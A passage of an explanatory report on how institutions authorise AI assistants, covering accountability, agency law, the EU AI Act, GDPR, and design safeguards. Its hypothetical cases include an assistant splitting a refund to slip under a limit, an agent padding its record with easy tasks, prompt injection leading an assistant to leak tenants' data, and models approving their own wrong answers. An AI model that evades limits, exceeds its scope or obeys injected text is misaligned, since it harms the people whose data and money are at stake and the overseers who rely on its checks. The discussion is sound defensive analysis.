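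Zheng and colleagues argue that at A2 a mistake appears as bad advice, which an engineer can catch, though they acknowledge that advice can make people's decisions worse. But an engineer with nothing to check the advice against may accept it. The consultants who used GPT-4 on the business problem also made the final decision themselves, and they got it wrong more often than consultants without AI.

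In both cases the company chose a level below the ceiling. The paper presents this as showing that the framework manages risk effectively, but its writers work for the company. The paper reports no error rates or accidents, and it does not compare these systems with similar ones that ran at a higher level or without a framework. The two cases show that reviewers can apply the scales and give intelligible reasons for their choices, but not that the choices prevented any harm.

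Trumpler and colleagues tested the effects of autonomy in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which players at each stage of a supply chain order stock from the stage before. They found only a weak link between agents' autonomy and costs. More autonomy helped the stages nearer the producer and harmed those nearer the customer. If real organisations are similar, a level of autonomy that works well in one department may be wrong for another, even with the same system.

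The ExxonMobil scales also have gaps that matter to smaller institutions. They rate the kind of work a system can do, such as planning or using tools, but not how often it does that work correctly, so a C4 rating is not evidence of capability as defined above. The scales also increase freedom from supervision and breadth of work together, from a single task at A1 to the whole organisation at A5. A simple program that does one harmless job unattended, which Feng and colleagues regard as a reasonable design, has no obvious place on them. A council could adopt the rule that capability is only a ceiling without adopting the scales.

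### What accuracy leaves out

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, gives one reason why even an accurate system should need permission. It argues that delegating involves more than splitting work into parts and handing them out, because it also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. According to the paper, delegation also requires clear boundaries for the role, a clear statement of what the person delegating wants, and some basis for trust. A test of accuracy contributes to trust but does not settle the other matters.

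The case for separating accuracy from permission can be set out in steps:

1. To authorise a task is to settle, among other things, who answers for the results.
2. Answering for the results takes a person who can explain what happened, correct it, and see that anyone harmed receives compensation.
3. Accuracy alone does not supply such a person.
4. Therefore, accuracy alone is not enough to authorise a system to do the task.

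A system that gets 99 per cent of 10,000 decisions right still gets 100 wrong. An institution can use the accuracy figure to estimate how many people will need help, but those people also need to know whom to ask.

The claim that answering for a decision requires a person is harder to defend, because software can do parts of the job. A language model can explain a decision, but Tomašev and colleagues note that its written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer. The Veterans Affairs model produced a justification for its verdict on ceiling lifts with no information about the contract. For compensation, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit money before it starts work and lose it if the work is faulty. This might pay the person harmed, but a person or company has to supply the money, and in hard cases the design still relies on a panel of human experts or AI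 agents to settle the dispute.

Requiring someone who can explain every output would also be too strict. Offices have used payroll software for decades without such a person. If a payslip is wrong, someone in the payroll team can find the rule or figure that caused the error, correct it and pay the difference. The argument requires only a person who understands the process well enough to find and fix mistakes and has the power to do so. An institution that names someone without that power has not met the condition. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which people with no real control over a system are there only to take the blame.

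Finding the right person becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the housing assistant sends part of a repair enquiry to a contractor's scheduling agent, which then consults a parts supplier's agent. No housing officer can realistically inspect what the supplier's agent does. Tomašev and colleagues suggest setting points in such a chain, called liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask a human for fresh authority. They have not tested this proposal. Because an agent cannot pay damages itself, the company behind it would have to agree in advance to accept the liability.

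The argument applies to a junior employee who negotiates contracts better than her director. Her company still requires the director's signature, and few people would think this irrational. She is a person who can explain what she did and correct a draft, but her position doesn't let her see the whole budget or commit the company's money to repair a bad deal. Being answerable therefore depends on the powers an institution gives someone as well as on what they can explain.

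Her case also shows that performance should have some influence on what she is permitted to do. After a year of good deals, a sensible company might let her sign contracts worth up to 10,000 pounds. Tomašev and colleagues recommend the same kind of graduated authority for AI agents, with spending caps and compulsory oversight for those that have not yet earned trust. They add that an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A manager should therefore check which contracts the employee handled before raising her limit, and which tasks an AI system handled before giving it more authority.

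Suppose that an AI system predicts very accurately which prisoners will reoffend, and a government lets it decide who gets parole. Legal questions aside, a prisoner whom the system refuses will want to know why, and to point out anything it got wrong. If the only answer he can get is that the system is usually right, nobody has examined his case in a way he can challenge.

Parole also makes accuracy difficult to measure. People can see the error when the system releases someone who commits another crime, but nobody finds out when it keeps someone in prison who would have lived peacefully. The reported accuracy can then rest mainly on the prisoners the system released. This is a reason to doubt any claim that the system or a human parole board "makes fewer errors" unless someone has found a way to estimate the hidden errors. It is not a reason to prefer human boards, because they have the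 same problem.

### When the system makes fewer errors than staff

Even so, for some tasks there will be good evidence that the system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose that staff get 80 of every 1,000 decisions wrong and a system would get 50 wrong. If staff keep the work, 30 more people in every thousand receive a wrong decision, and they will probably never learn that a better method was available. An office that defends this in the name of accountability may mainly be protecting itself, since people tend to complain more about a machine's mistakes than about familiar human ones. The fact that machines can't be held responsible is not enough to dismiss this objection, because someone who loses a home through a clerk's error is no better off for knowing who made it.

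Under the argument about answerability, the office can hand the work to the system, but it must first put someone in charge of the results. Zheng and colleagues accept that a company may run a system at its capability ceiling if the company understands the risks and manages them adequately. If the office can appoint someone to answer for the decisions, set up appeals and pay for mistakes, the objection and the argument both support authorising the system.

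The office also needs to count the errors that remain after people have had the chance to correct them. The figures below continue the invented example.

| Who decides 1,000 cases | Wrong at first | Corrected on appeal | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| System, when nobody can trace its reasons | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| System, when appeal staff can see the facts it used and overrule it | 50 | 30 | 20 |

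The system makes fewer mistakes either way, but it leaves more people with a wrong decision if the appeals process is weak and fewer if the process is better. A manager who has only the first column cannot tell which situation the office is in. The kind of error also matters. Thirty late replies do less harm than one missed gas leak, and a system that misreads a rule may misapply it in every case, whereas staff tend to misread rules in different ways.

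Accuracy is still a reason to authorise a system, and sometimes a strong one. If an office could supply the missing appeals process at a reasonable cost and chooses not to, it is responsible for the extra errors its staff make in the meantime. It should give reasons for refusing the system, as it should for approving it. This reply also does not justify a signature from someone who never changes anything, because such a person corrects no errors and gives the public a false idea of who is in control.

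People still disagree about decisions for which nobody can provide a usable explanation, however much the institution spends. Someone who judges only by outcomes will still want the more accurate system to decide parole, while someone who thinks a prisoner is owed reasons will accept some additional errors to provide them, but will find it hard to say how many. The two papers on frameworks do not settle this, and better measurements would not either. The question seldom arises for drafting letters or sorting requests, because an institution can usually provide both accuracy and an explanation.

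### Steps that nobody mentioned

Once an institution has authorised a task, it still has to work out which steps the authorisation covers. Most tasks take several steps, and nobody lists them all when asking for something. A manager might ask for a reply to a complaint about a leaking roof without mentioning the need to open the repair history, but the reply will be useless without it.

The common law of agency, which governs people (agents) who act on behalf of others (principals), has long dealt with this problem. An agent has express authority to do what the principal has told them to do. They also have implied authority to take the steps necessary or incidental to it, as a reasonable person in their position would understand the principal's wishes. An agent selling a car for its owner may normally advertise it and show it to buyers, but this does not entitle them to lend it to a friend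 for a month in the hope of a sale. If the owner has forbidden advertising, the agent has no implied authority to advertise.

An AI system is not a legal person, so the law of agency does not apply to it as it does to an estate agent or a company director. The distinction is still useful to anyone writing an authorisation. Suppose the council authorises its assistant to draft replies to complaints about repairs. The assistant needs to read the property's repair history to do this. Reading the neighbours' files might improve the reply, but the assistant can do the task without them, and the neighbours have an interest in who reads their files. Booking a plumber might please the tenant but is a different task. Sending the reply is also a separate action, since the council authorised only a draft, and a tenant may rely on a promise in a letter even if no officer has read it.

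The purpose of a limit matters as well as its wording. An assistant authorised to approve refunds under 50 pounds could settle a 90-pound claim with two payments of 45. Each payment would be within the limit, but together they would defeat its purpose. A human clerk would probably recognise this as cheating. Unless an institution has tested the case or built the limit into its payments software, it should not assume that an AI system will recognise it too.

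Requiring explicit permission for every step would also cause trouble, because staff who have to approve each document the assistant opens will soon approve every request without reading it. A workable authorisation can leave routine steps implied and name the ones with consequences of their own: spending money, disclosing personal data, contacting someone outside the office, changing an official record, deleting anything, or passing work to another system. Tomašev and colleagues draw a similar line between drafting an email and sending it, and between flagging a database entry and deleting the database. Both actions in each pair require much the same ability, but only the first is easy to undo.

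### What developers tell their models about scope

AI companies also write rules about staying within a task. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, contains a rule headed "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy". OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither businesses that build on its models nor users can switch it off. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added the rule in September 2025 as its models began to take actions as well as converse. The notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions mention no change to it.

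Under this rule, the user and the assistant should share an understanding of which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. Side effects include the time and money it spends and the data it uses. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a business trip to London, with everything booked through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant restates the request with details added, including a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks the user to confirm. The user had not mentioned a budget, and the exchange makes a vague permission definite.

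Agreement can be implicit. If a coding product has an option to apply changes automatically, a user who selects it and asks for a fix has agreed to changes in the code. OpenAI's release notes compare the arrangement with a consultant working to an agreed scope of work and accept "explicit or implicit agreement", which resembles implied authority. OpenAI also warns that people who must confirm trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything.

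OpenAI is stricter than the common law in one respect. In some emergencies, the law allows an agent who cannot reach the principal to exceed instructions to protect the principal's interests. OpenAI tells its models not to act outside the agreed scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. If a wider scope would give a much better result, the assistant should say so and seek approval. For example, an assistant may advise a user who has fallen out with a colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own to settle the matter. Under this rule, an assistant that can't reach anyone may leave a preventable problem alone, but the institution does not have to rely on the system's judgment of when an exception is justified.

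A deployer can copy the practical measures that come with the rule. OpenAI wants a scope recorded in a form that software can check, with entries such as the tools allowed, the maximum cost and the latest time. Every scope needs a time limit, after which the assistant stops until someone confirms a new one. If the assistant passes work to other agents, they must keep to the same scope. OpenAI forbids hacking, deception, acquiring resources and creating further agents unless the instructions explicitly authorise them. Under a second rule, the assistant should prefer reversible actions, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them.

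None of this shows the model whether the person giving the instruction was entitled to give it. A housing officer and the assistant could agree on a clear scope for ranking applicants, with a deadline and a list of tools, and the assistant could keep to it exactly. But if only a committee may authorise the ranking, the assistant would still be acting without the council's authorisation. OpenAI's rule governs the relationship between a model and its user, so the institution has to decide separately what its users may ask for.

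The rules also describe intended behaviour, and models do not always behave as intended. OpenAI states in the *Model Spec* that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is used in training them. When announcing it, Anthropic cautioned that "Claude’s outputs might not always adhere to the constitution’s ideals". A deployer can therefore use these documents to learn what a developer intended, but needs tests to find out how closely a model matches those intentions.

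The same caution applies to limits an office writes into its instructions for the assistant. An instruction not to issue refunds above 50 pounds is a weaker safeguard than a payments system that blocks them.

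## When a new task changes what the law requires

An institution that gives an AI system a new task may take on new legal duties, even if the software has not changed. Many safety laws base a product's requirements on the use its maker states for it. A thermometer that reads one degree high is good enough for roasting meat, but not for deciding whether a baby has a fever. A clinic that bought a kitchen thermometer could not rely on the maker's tests, because the maker tested it for cooking.

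### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies this idea to software. Article 3 defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of that use (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's changes). The evidence of that intended use is the provider's instructions, advertisements and other sales material, and technical documentation.

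The Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs an independent safety assessment, such as some medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III. That list includes uses in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only do a narrow procedural task. A provider that relies on the exemption must record its reasons and register the system. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate them.

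These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Data protection and discrimination law apply in the meantime.

The Act also has an exception for older systems. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exception depends on design and does not mention purpose, so an employer that starts using software to screen applicants in November 2027, and never alters it, might be able to claim the exception. An employer that has used the same software only for drafting, and starts screening with it in 2028, has a weaker claim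 if the software was not high-risk before.

### From drafting to screening

Suppose a company buys a general assistant to draft letters and job advertisements. A year later, its recruiters start pasting in applications and asking the assistant for a shortlist. Annex III does not list drafting letters, but it does list recruitment, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The exemption is unlikely to apply, because the assistant would be evaluating people from their personal data.

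A tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice, as Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The law firm Arthur Cox says this is because having a person involved does not change what the system is for. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status, so a company cannot use it to avoid that status.

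The next step is to work out whether the supplier or the company has to meet the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The answer therefore depends on what the supplier originally intended. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if the supplier presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses from the beginning. A line in the terms of service is not enough to exclude them if the marketing promotes them.

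| How the supplier presents the assistant | Its status before any screening | The company's position once it screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| For drafting, with recruitment clearly excluded in every document | Not high-risk | It becomes the provider |
| For almost any office work, with no consistent limits | Already high-risk | It is a deployer, and the supplier is the provider |
| For almost any office work, with recruitment excluded only in the terms of service | Already high-risk if the marketing promotes such uses | It is probably a deployer, but it may be breaking the supplier's terms |

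EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces Article 16, which makes a provider responsible for making sure its system meets all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. As a provider, the company would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a formal conformity assessment for software that another firm built.

The original supplier then stops being the provider of that particular system, but normally has to help the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this help includes enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. However, the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. The company in the first row of the table, which has the most to prove, therefore has the weakest claim to the evidence. Another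 paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs, but the Act does not explain how this applies to a supplier that has ruled out the use.

It is also unclear when a new use counts as modifying the purpose. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for predictable uses outside a system's intended purpose. A recruiter who tries the assistant on one application may only have misused it. If the head of personnel tells all recruiters to use it for shortlisting, it is much easier to argue that the company has changed the purpose. The Commission is preparing further guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, a company that wants to use the assistant for screening should first ask the supplier in writing whether the intended purpose covers it.

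The purpose of a high-risk system can also change. Suppose the company buys a tool assessed for screening applicants and later uses it to choose staff for redundancy. Both uses concern employment, but under the Act a change counts as a substantial modification if the original assessment did not plan for it and it alters the purpose assessed. A deployer that makes such a change becomes the provider, even though the system was high-risk before and remains so.

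### What deployers must do, and when they must look again

If the supplier remains the provider, the company still has duties under Article 26. The company must follow the system's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must monitor the system, keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, and stop using the system if it has reason to think even correct use presents a serious risk. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system to help make decisions about them.

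Few of these duties would have applied when the assistant only drafted letters, so a manager who compares the two tasks should include the work and expense of meeting them in the estimate for screening. The duty to follow the instructions also limits which tasks the assistant can take on later, because a deployer must follow all of the instructions, not just the parts that suit a new task.

Article 27 adds an assessment of the effects on people's fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for certain credit and insurance decisions. A public hospital that screens job applicants would have to do one, but an ordinary private employer would not. Before first use, the deployer must describe:

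- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The deployer must update this information if it considers that any of it has changed. This duty covers more than new types of task. The hospital would also change what it described if it started using the system every day instead of once a month, or had one person check the shortlists instead of two. Since the 2026 amendments, a deployer can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them. But the deployer has to notice the change before it can update the information, and this is difficult with scope creep.

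Canada has a simpler rule for its federal departments. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards. The department must review and update its answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. Because a change in scope is enough to require a review, a manager who adds a task does not first have to decide whether it changes a legal category. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, so a new task that raises the score can require a person to make decisions the system used to make.

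### Medical software and changes agreed in advance

Medical device law has used intended purpose for much longer than AI law has. In the UK, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing or treating disease. NHS England's April 2025 guidance covers AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write the notes. Under this guidance, a product that only turns speech into text is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that uses generative AI to summarise the consultation probably is, because a clinician may rely on what the summary includes and leaves out.

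An AI scribe that also suggests diagnoses, tests or prescriptions influences what happens to the patient, so it may belong in a higher risk class. Makers of devices in the lowest class can generally declare compliance themselves, but in higher classes an independent body must examine the evidence. A hospital that receives a "suggested orders" button in an update should therefore ask the supplier whether the device's stated purpose and risk class cover it, and leave the button off until it has an answer.

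A clinician can make the same change without an update by pasting a transcript into another assistant and asking for a diagnosis. The supplier's evidence about transcription does not cover this use. Social workers who use transcription tools to draft care plans have made a similar change, but outside medicine there may be no device regulator whose rules apply.

If every change reopened the assessment, makers would have little reason to improve a device after its release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with this through predetermined change control plans. In 2022, Congress gave it the power to approve them, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The maker submits a plan with its application to sell the device, describing the specific changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results the new version must achieve, and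 the benefits and risks of the changes. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a device looks for signs of stroke in brain scans from two models of scanner. A plan could allow the maker to retrain the software on more scans, or to add a third model of scanner, and release the new version only if it still finds at least 95 per cent of strokes in a set of test scans. The plan could not allow the device to start recommending treatment, because changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A general promise to "improve the software over time" would also fail, because the FDA would have nothing specific to assess.

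These plans help with improvements to a task that a regulator has already examined, but do little for an institution that wants to add a different task. They also belong to the maker, so a hospital cannot use one to justify its own new use of a device. Similarly, the EU AI Act's definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in its original assessment. A regulator can also suspend a rule for a trial, as Utah did for prescribing, which a later section describes.

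### Decisions that an institution may not simply hand over

Some laws limit who or what may make a decision, however well an AI system performs. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a job interview would usually count as a significant effect. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

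An institution cannot avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves everything. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that when the German agency SCHUFA produced a credit score for a bank, producing the score could itself be the automated decision if the bank's choice drew heavily on it. A shortlist can work the same way. If recruiters read only the 20 applications the assistant ranks highest, the assistant has in practice rejected the others. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22, separately from its changes to the AI Act, so institutions need to check the wording in force when they decide.

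The UK has loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations automate significant decisions on wider grounds if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

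The invented housing office would come under these UK rules. Housing applications often mention illness or disability, so ranking applicants would probably fall under the stricter limits unless an officer had a real part in each decision. In England, an older law, the Local Government Act 1972, generally allows a council to delegate its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and software is none of these. The assistant might still prepare a ranking for an officer to consider, but letting the ranking stand as the decision would be a serious legal risk for the council. The EU AI Act would not normally cover a UK council whose system affects only local tenants. The UK government advises public bodies to check human rights, equality and data protection law, as well as any AI laws that apply.

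The United States has a comparable rule for federal agencies. An inherently governmental function is one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The rule was developed to stop agencies from handing such work to private contractors, not with AI in mind. Contractors can usually analyse data or prepare options for an official, but they cannot commit the government to a course of action. Federal procurement rules have long listed awarding and terminating contracts as inherently governmental. On that basis, the Department of Veterans Affairs could use a language model to find contracts worth examining, but a federal employee had to decide whether to cancel one. The employee's signature would meet the purpose of the rule only if they used their own judgment.

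These laws generally allow a system to gather facts, check forms or draft a recommendation. How they apply to a proposed task therefore depends on what the person does with the system's output and whether they have the time and information to disagree with it.

### Do these rules fit general assistants?

A law based on intended purpose works best for a product with one main use. A general assistant can draft poems, contracts and shortlists, and its supplier cannot list every use in advance. If the supplier describes it broadly, it may count as high-risk under the draft guidelines because of uses that most customers never attempt. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads the draft as creating a presumption that such systems are high-risk and warns that this may set a high bar. Many suppliers advertise their assistants for recruitment and public-sector decisions, so they could not rely on terms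 of service that exclude those uses. If the supplier describes the assistant narrowly, a customer who uses it for something else may become a provider.

The products also keep changing. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that the Act will work in practice only if it accounts for how often AI systems change.

The best reply is that the harm from a general assistant still depends on how people use it. A clumsy sentence in a job advertisement does little harm, but if the same model misreads an application, the applicant may miss out on a job. A law based only on what the model can do would have to impose the stricter duties on both uses or on neither. The supplier may not know which task a customer has chosen, but the customer does, and can state it as definitely as the purpose of any older product, for example "shortlist applicants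 for warehouse jobs from their application forms".

This reply justifies examining each new use, but it does not show that the duties always fall on the right party. An employer knows why it wants a shortlist but seldom knows how the supplier trained the model or which groups of applicants the model treats badly. The supplier that most clearly ruled out use in recruitment is least obliged to share this information. A large company might negotiate for it, but a small charity will probably have to buy a product whose supplier accepts responsibility for screening, or keep the task with its staff.

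The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that consultation on the draft closed in July 2026 and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. If the Commission drops its position on broadly marketed assistants, fewer of these products will be high-risk when a customer buys them, and more of the employers that use them for screening will become providers.

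## How separately safe tasks can be unsafe together

The housing office could test each of its four proposed tasks, find someone entitled to authorise it and meet the legal duties that come with it, yet still miss a risk, because some risks arise only when one system does several tasks. For example, when the assistant drafts a reply accepting that a tenant has overpaid, that reply becomes the evidence for a refund. If the same assistant also approves refunds, nobody else has examined the claim.

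The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tasks. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n tasks, because each task can pair with n − 1 others and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice. Some risks arise only when three tasks are combined, and the number of groups of three grows faster still.

| Tasks | Pairs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 15 | 20 |
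| 12 | 66 | 220 |

Most of these combinations are harmless. Translating leaflets and sorting repair requests, for example, use different information, and neither relies on the other's results. A combination needs attention if the tasks share data or tools, if one task provides input to another or checks its results, or if the office could not cope with losing both at once. An office with 12 tasks can write down what each one reads, what it can change and which other tasks it checks, and then look for overlaps instead of comparing all 66 pairs.

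### Private records, strangers' text and outgoing messages

A language model receives its instructions and its working material as text, and it does not reliably keep them apart. Text from a stranger can therefore cause it to do something that nobody in the office asked for. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it as an unsolved weakness in all language models. The rule is a way to design agents so that prompt injection does less damage when it happens. It concerns three properties:

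- the agent can take in text from untrustworthy sources;
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session (a stretch of work during which the same text stays available to the model). If a job needs all three, the agent must not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

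The housing office could break this rule by combining two tasks that each satisfy it. When the assistant answers policy questions, it reads messages from the public and sends replies, but it cannot open tenants' files. To draft replies to complaints, it would read messages and open files, but an officer would send the replies. If the office runs both tasks in one session, the assistant can read messages from the public, open tenants' files and send replies. A stranger's message could then lead it to disclose someone else's details, even though each task's assessment was correct.

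The simplest remedy is to run the two tasks in separate sessions with separate access. Meta also describes other remedies for an email assistant, which could read only messages from trusted senders, work without private data, or have a person check each outgoing message. It can be difficult to tell which text is trustworthy. For example, a tenant's file belongs to the council but may contain letters from neighbours and contractors, so the office cannot treat everything in it as text it wrote itself.

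Meta illustrates the rule with hypothetical agents and does not measure how much harm the rule prevents. It also warns that the rule does not address unnecessary access or an agent's own mistakes. For example, an agent that never sees a stranger's text can still delete the wrong records. Meta also warns that a person may confirm a warning without reading it.

### Can a second copy of the model approve the first one's work?

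Many organisations have one person prepare a payment and another approve it, an arrangement called separation of duties. A mistake gets through only if both people miss it, and a fraud usually needs both to take part. If the assistant both prepares and approves refunds, the office loses this protection, however well the assistant does each task.

If the model gets five refunds in 100 wrong, a second copy that reviews the refunds may approve the same mistakes.

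*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions about medical images. Each model answered and then judged its own answer in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71 per cent of their wrong answers. At that rate, three or four of the five wrong refunds would go through.

Each model also judged wrong answers from all six models, with nothing to show which model had produced them. Even after adjustment for differences in how lenient the models were and how convincing their errors were, the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90 per cent of its own.

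Hiding the first answer and asking the model to start again did not solve the problem, because 79.0 per cent of the time it produced the same error or a compatible one. Having the model check one specific detail that would show whether the answer was wrong worked better. For a refund, this might mean checking whether the tenant's account shows two payments for the same week, which ordinary accounting software can do. These were small models, and most of them accepted wrong answers much more readily on medical questions than on general ones, so the 71 per cent figure does not predict the rate for refunds.

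A model from another company should make a better approver, but models from different companies still share errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems with known answers. Checking improved results most when the checker came from a different family of models, and least when a model checked itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. An office that buys the two best models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

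A formula from survey statistics converts shared errors into a number of independent opinions:

effective opinions = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent opinions. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one. Kohli's figures for human annotators were 4.0 to 5.8 independent opinions, so people share mistakes too, though apparently to a lesser degree.

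For a preparer and an approver, k is 2. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. Two models would then be worth about 1.3 independent opinions if they come from the same family and 1.5 if they don't. But using different families does not reliably help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an advantage on one set of questions, but on another, models from different families shared slightly more errors than models from the same family.

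Using more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. The panel in *SynthAVE*, however, outperformed each of its members. It is easier for an approver to help than for a panel, because an approver only has to stop some errors without blocking too much correct work.

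Two copies of one model therefore do not restore separation of duties, and a model from another family restores it only partly. For refunds, the office would do better to have software compare each payment with the rent account and an officer approve the unusual ones. This check depends on the officer reading the requests, which the next section discusses.

### When every task depends on the same system

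Suppose five tasks run on five separate systems, and each system fails on one working day in 100, independently of the others. The office loses a task on about five days in 100, almost always just one, and staff can probably do it by hand. If all five tasks run on one assistant with the same failure rate, the office loses all five on one day in 100. The average amount of lost work is the same, but staff who can cover one task may be unable to cover five. The office should decide beforehand which task to restore first, presumably reports of dangerous repairs, and keep enough people who know how to do it.

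A faulty update can be worse than an outage because the assistant keeps working while making errors. If an update makes it misread dates, it may give tenants wrong deadlines, miscalculate refunds and misjudge how long a repair has been waiting. Three teams could each treat their own errors as a small local problem. Someone needs to see the errors from all the tasks together, and the office should ask its supplier whether it can return to the previous version.

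Shared weaknesses can also affect the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each chose a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers had ranked applicants at random. Part of the difference is legitimate, since the employers were filling the same job and some applicants were a poor match for it. But a tenant whose letters the assistant tends to misunderstand could similarly receive wrong advice, lose a refund and get a low place in the housing ranking.

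### Least privilege and excessive agency

Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should have access only to what its authorised task needs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without showing which actions are authorised.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, guidance from an open community of software security specialists, divides the problem into three parts. Its example is an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email:

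- **Functions** are the actions its tools offer. The assistant needs a tool that reads messages, but the developer may have chosen one that can also send them.
- **Permissions** are what its account can do in other systems. A read-only login would prevent the assistant from sending anything, even with the wrong tool.
- **Autonomy** is how far it can act without approval. If the assistant does need to write messages, the user can review each one and press "send".

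Each limit can prevent harm if another fails. OWASP also advises developers to enforce limits in the systems the agent uses rather than rely on the model to decide which actions are allowed.

OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list of the ten main risks in language-model applications. According to the trade publication SC Media, excessive agency is now third, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. It was sixth in the 2025 list.

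An institution that keeps adding tasks can give an assistant more access than it needs for any one of them, even if each permission is reasonable. The assistant needs repair histories for complaints, the payments system for refunds and income records for the housing ranking. If all the tasks use one login, the assistant has access to all three whenever it is working, even when someone has only asked about bin collections. The office should give each task its own login and remove it when the task ends.

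### The Replit database

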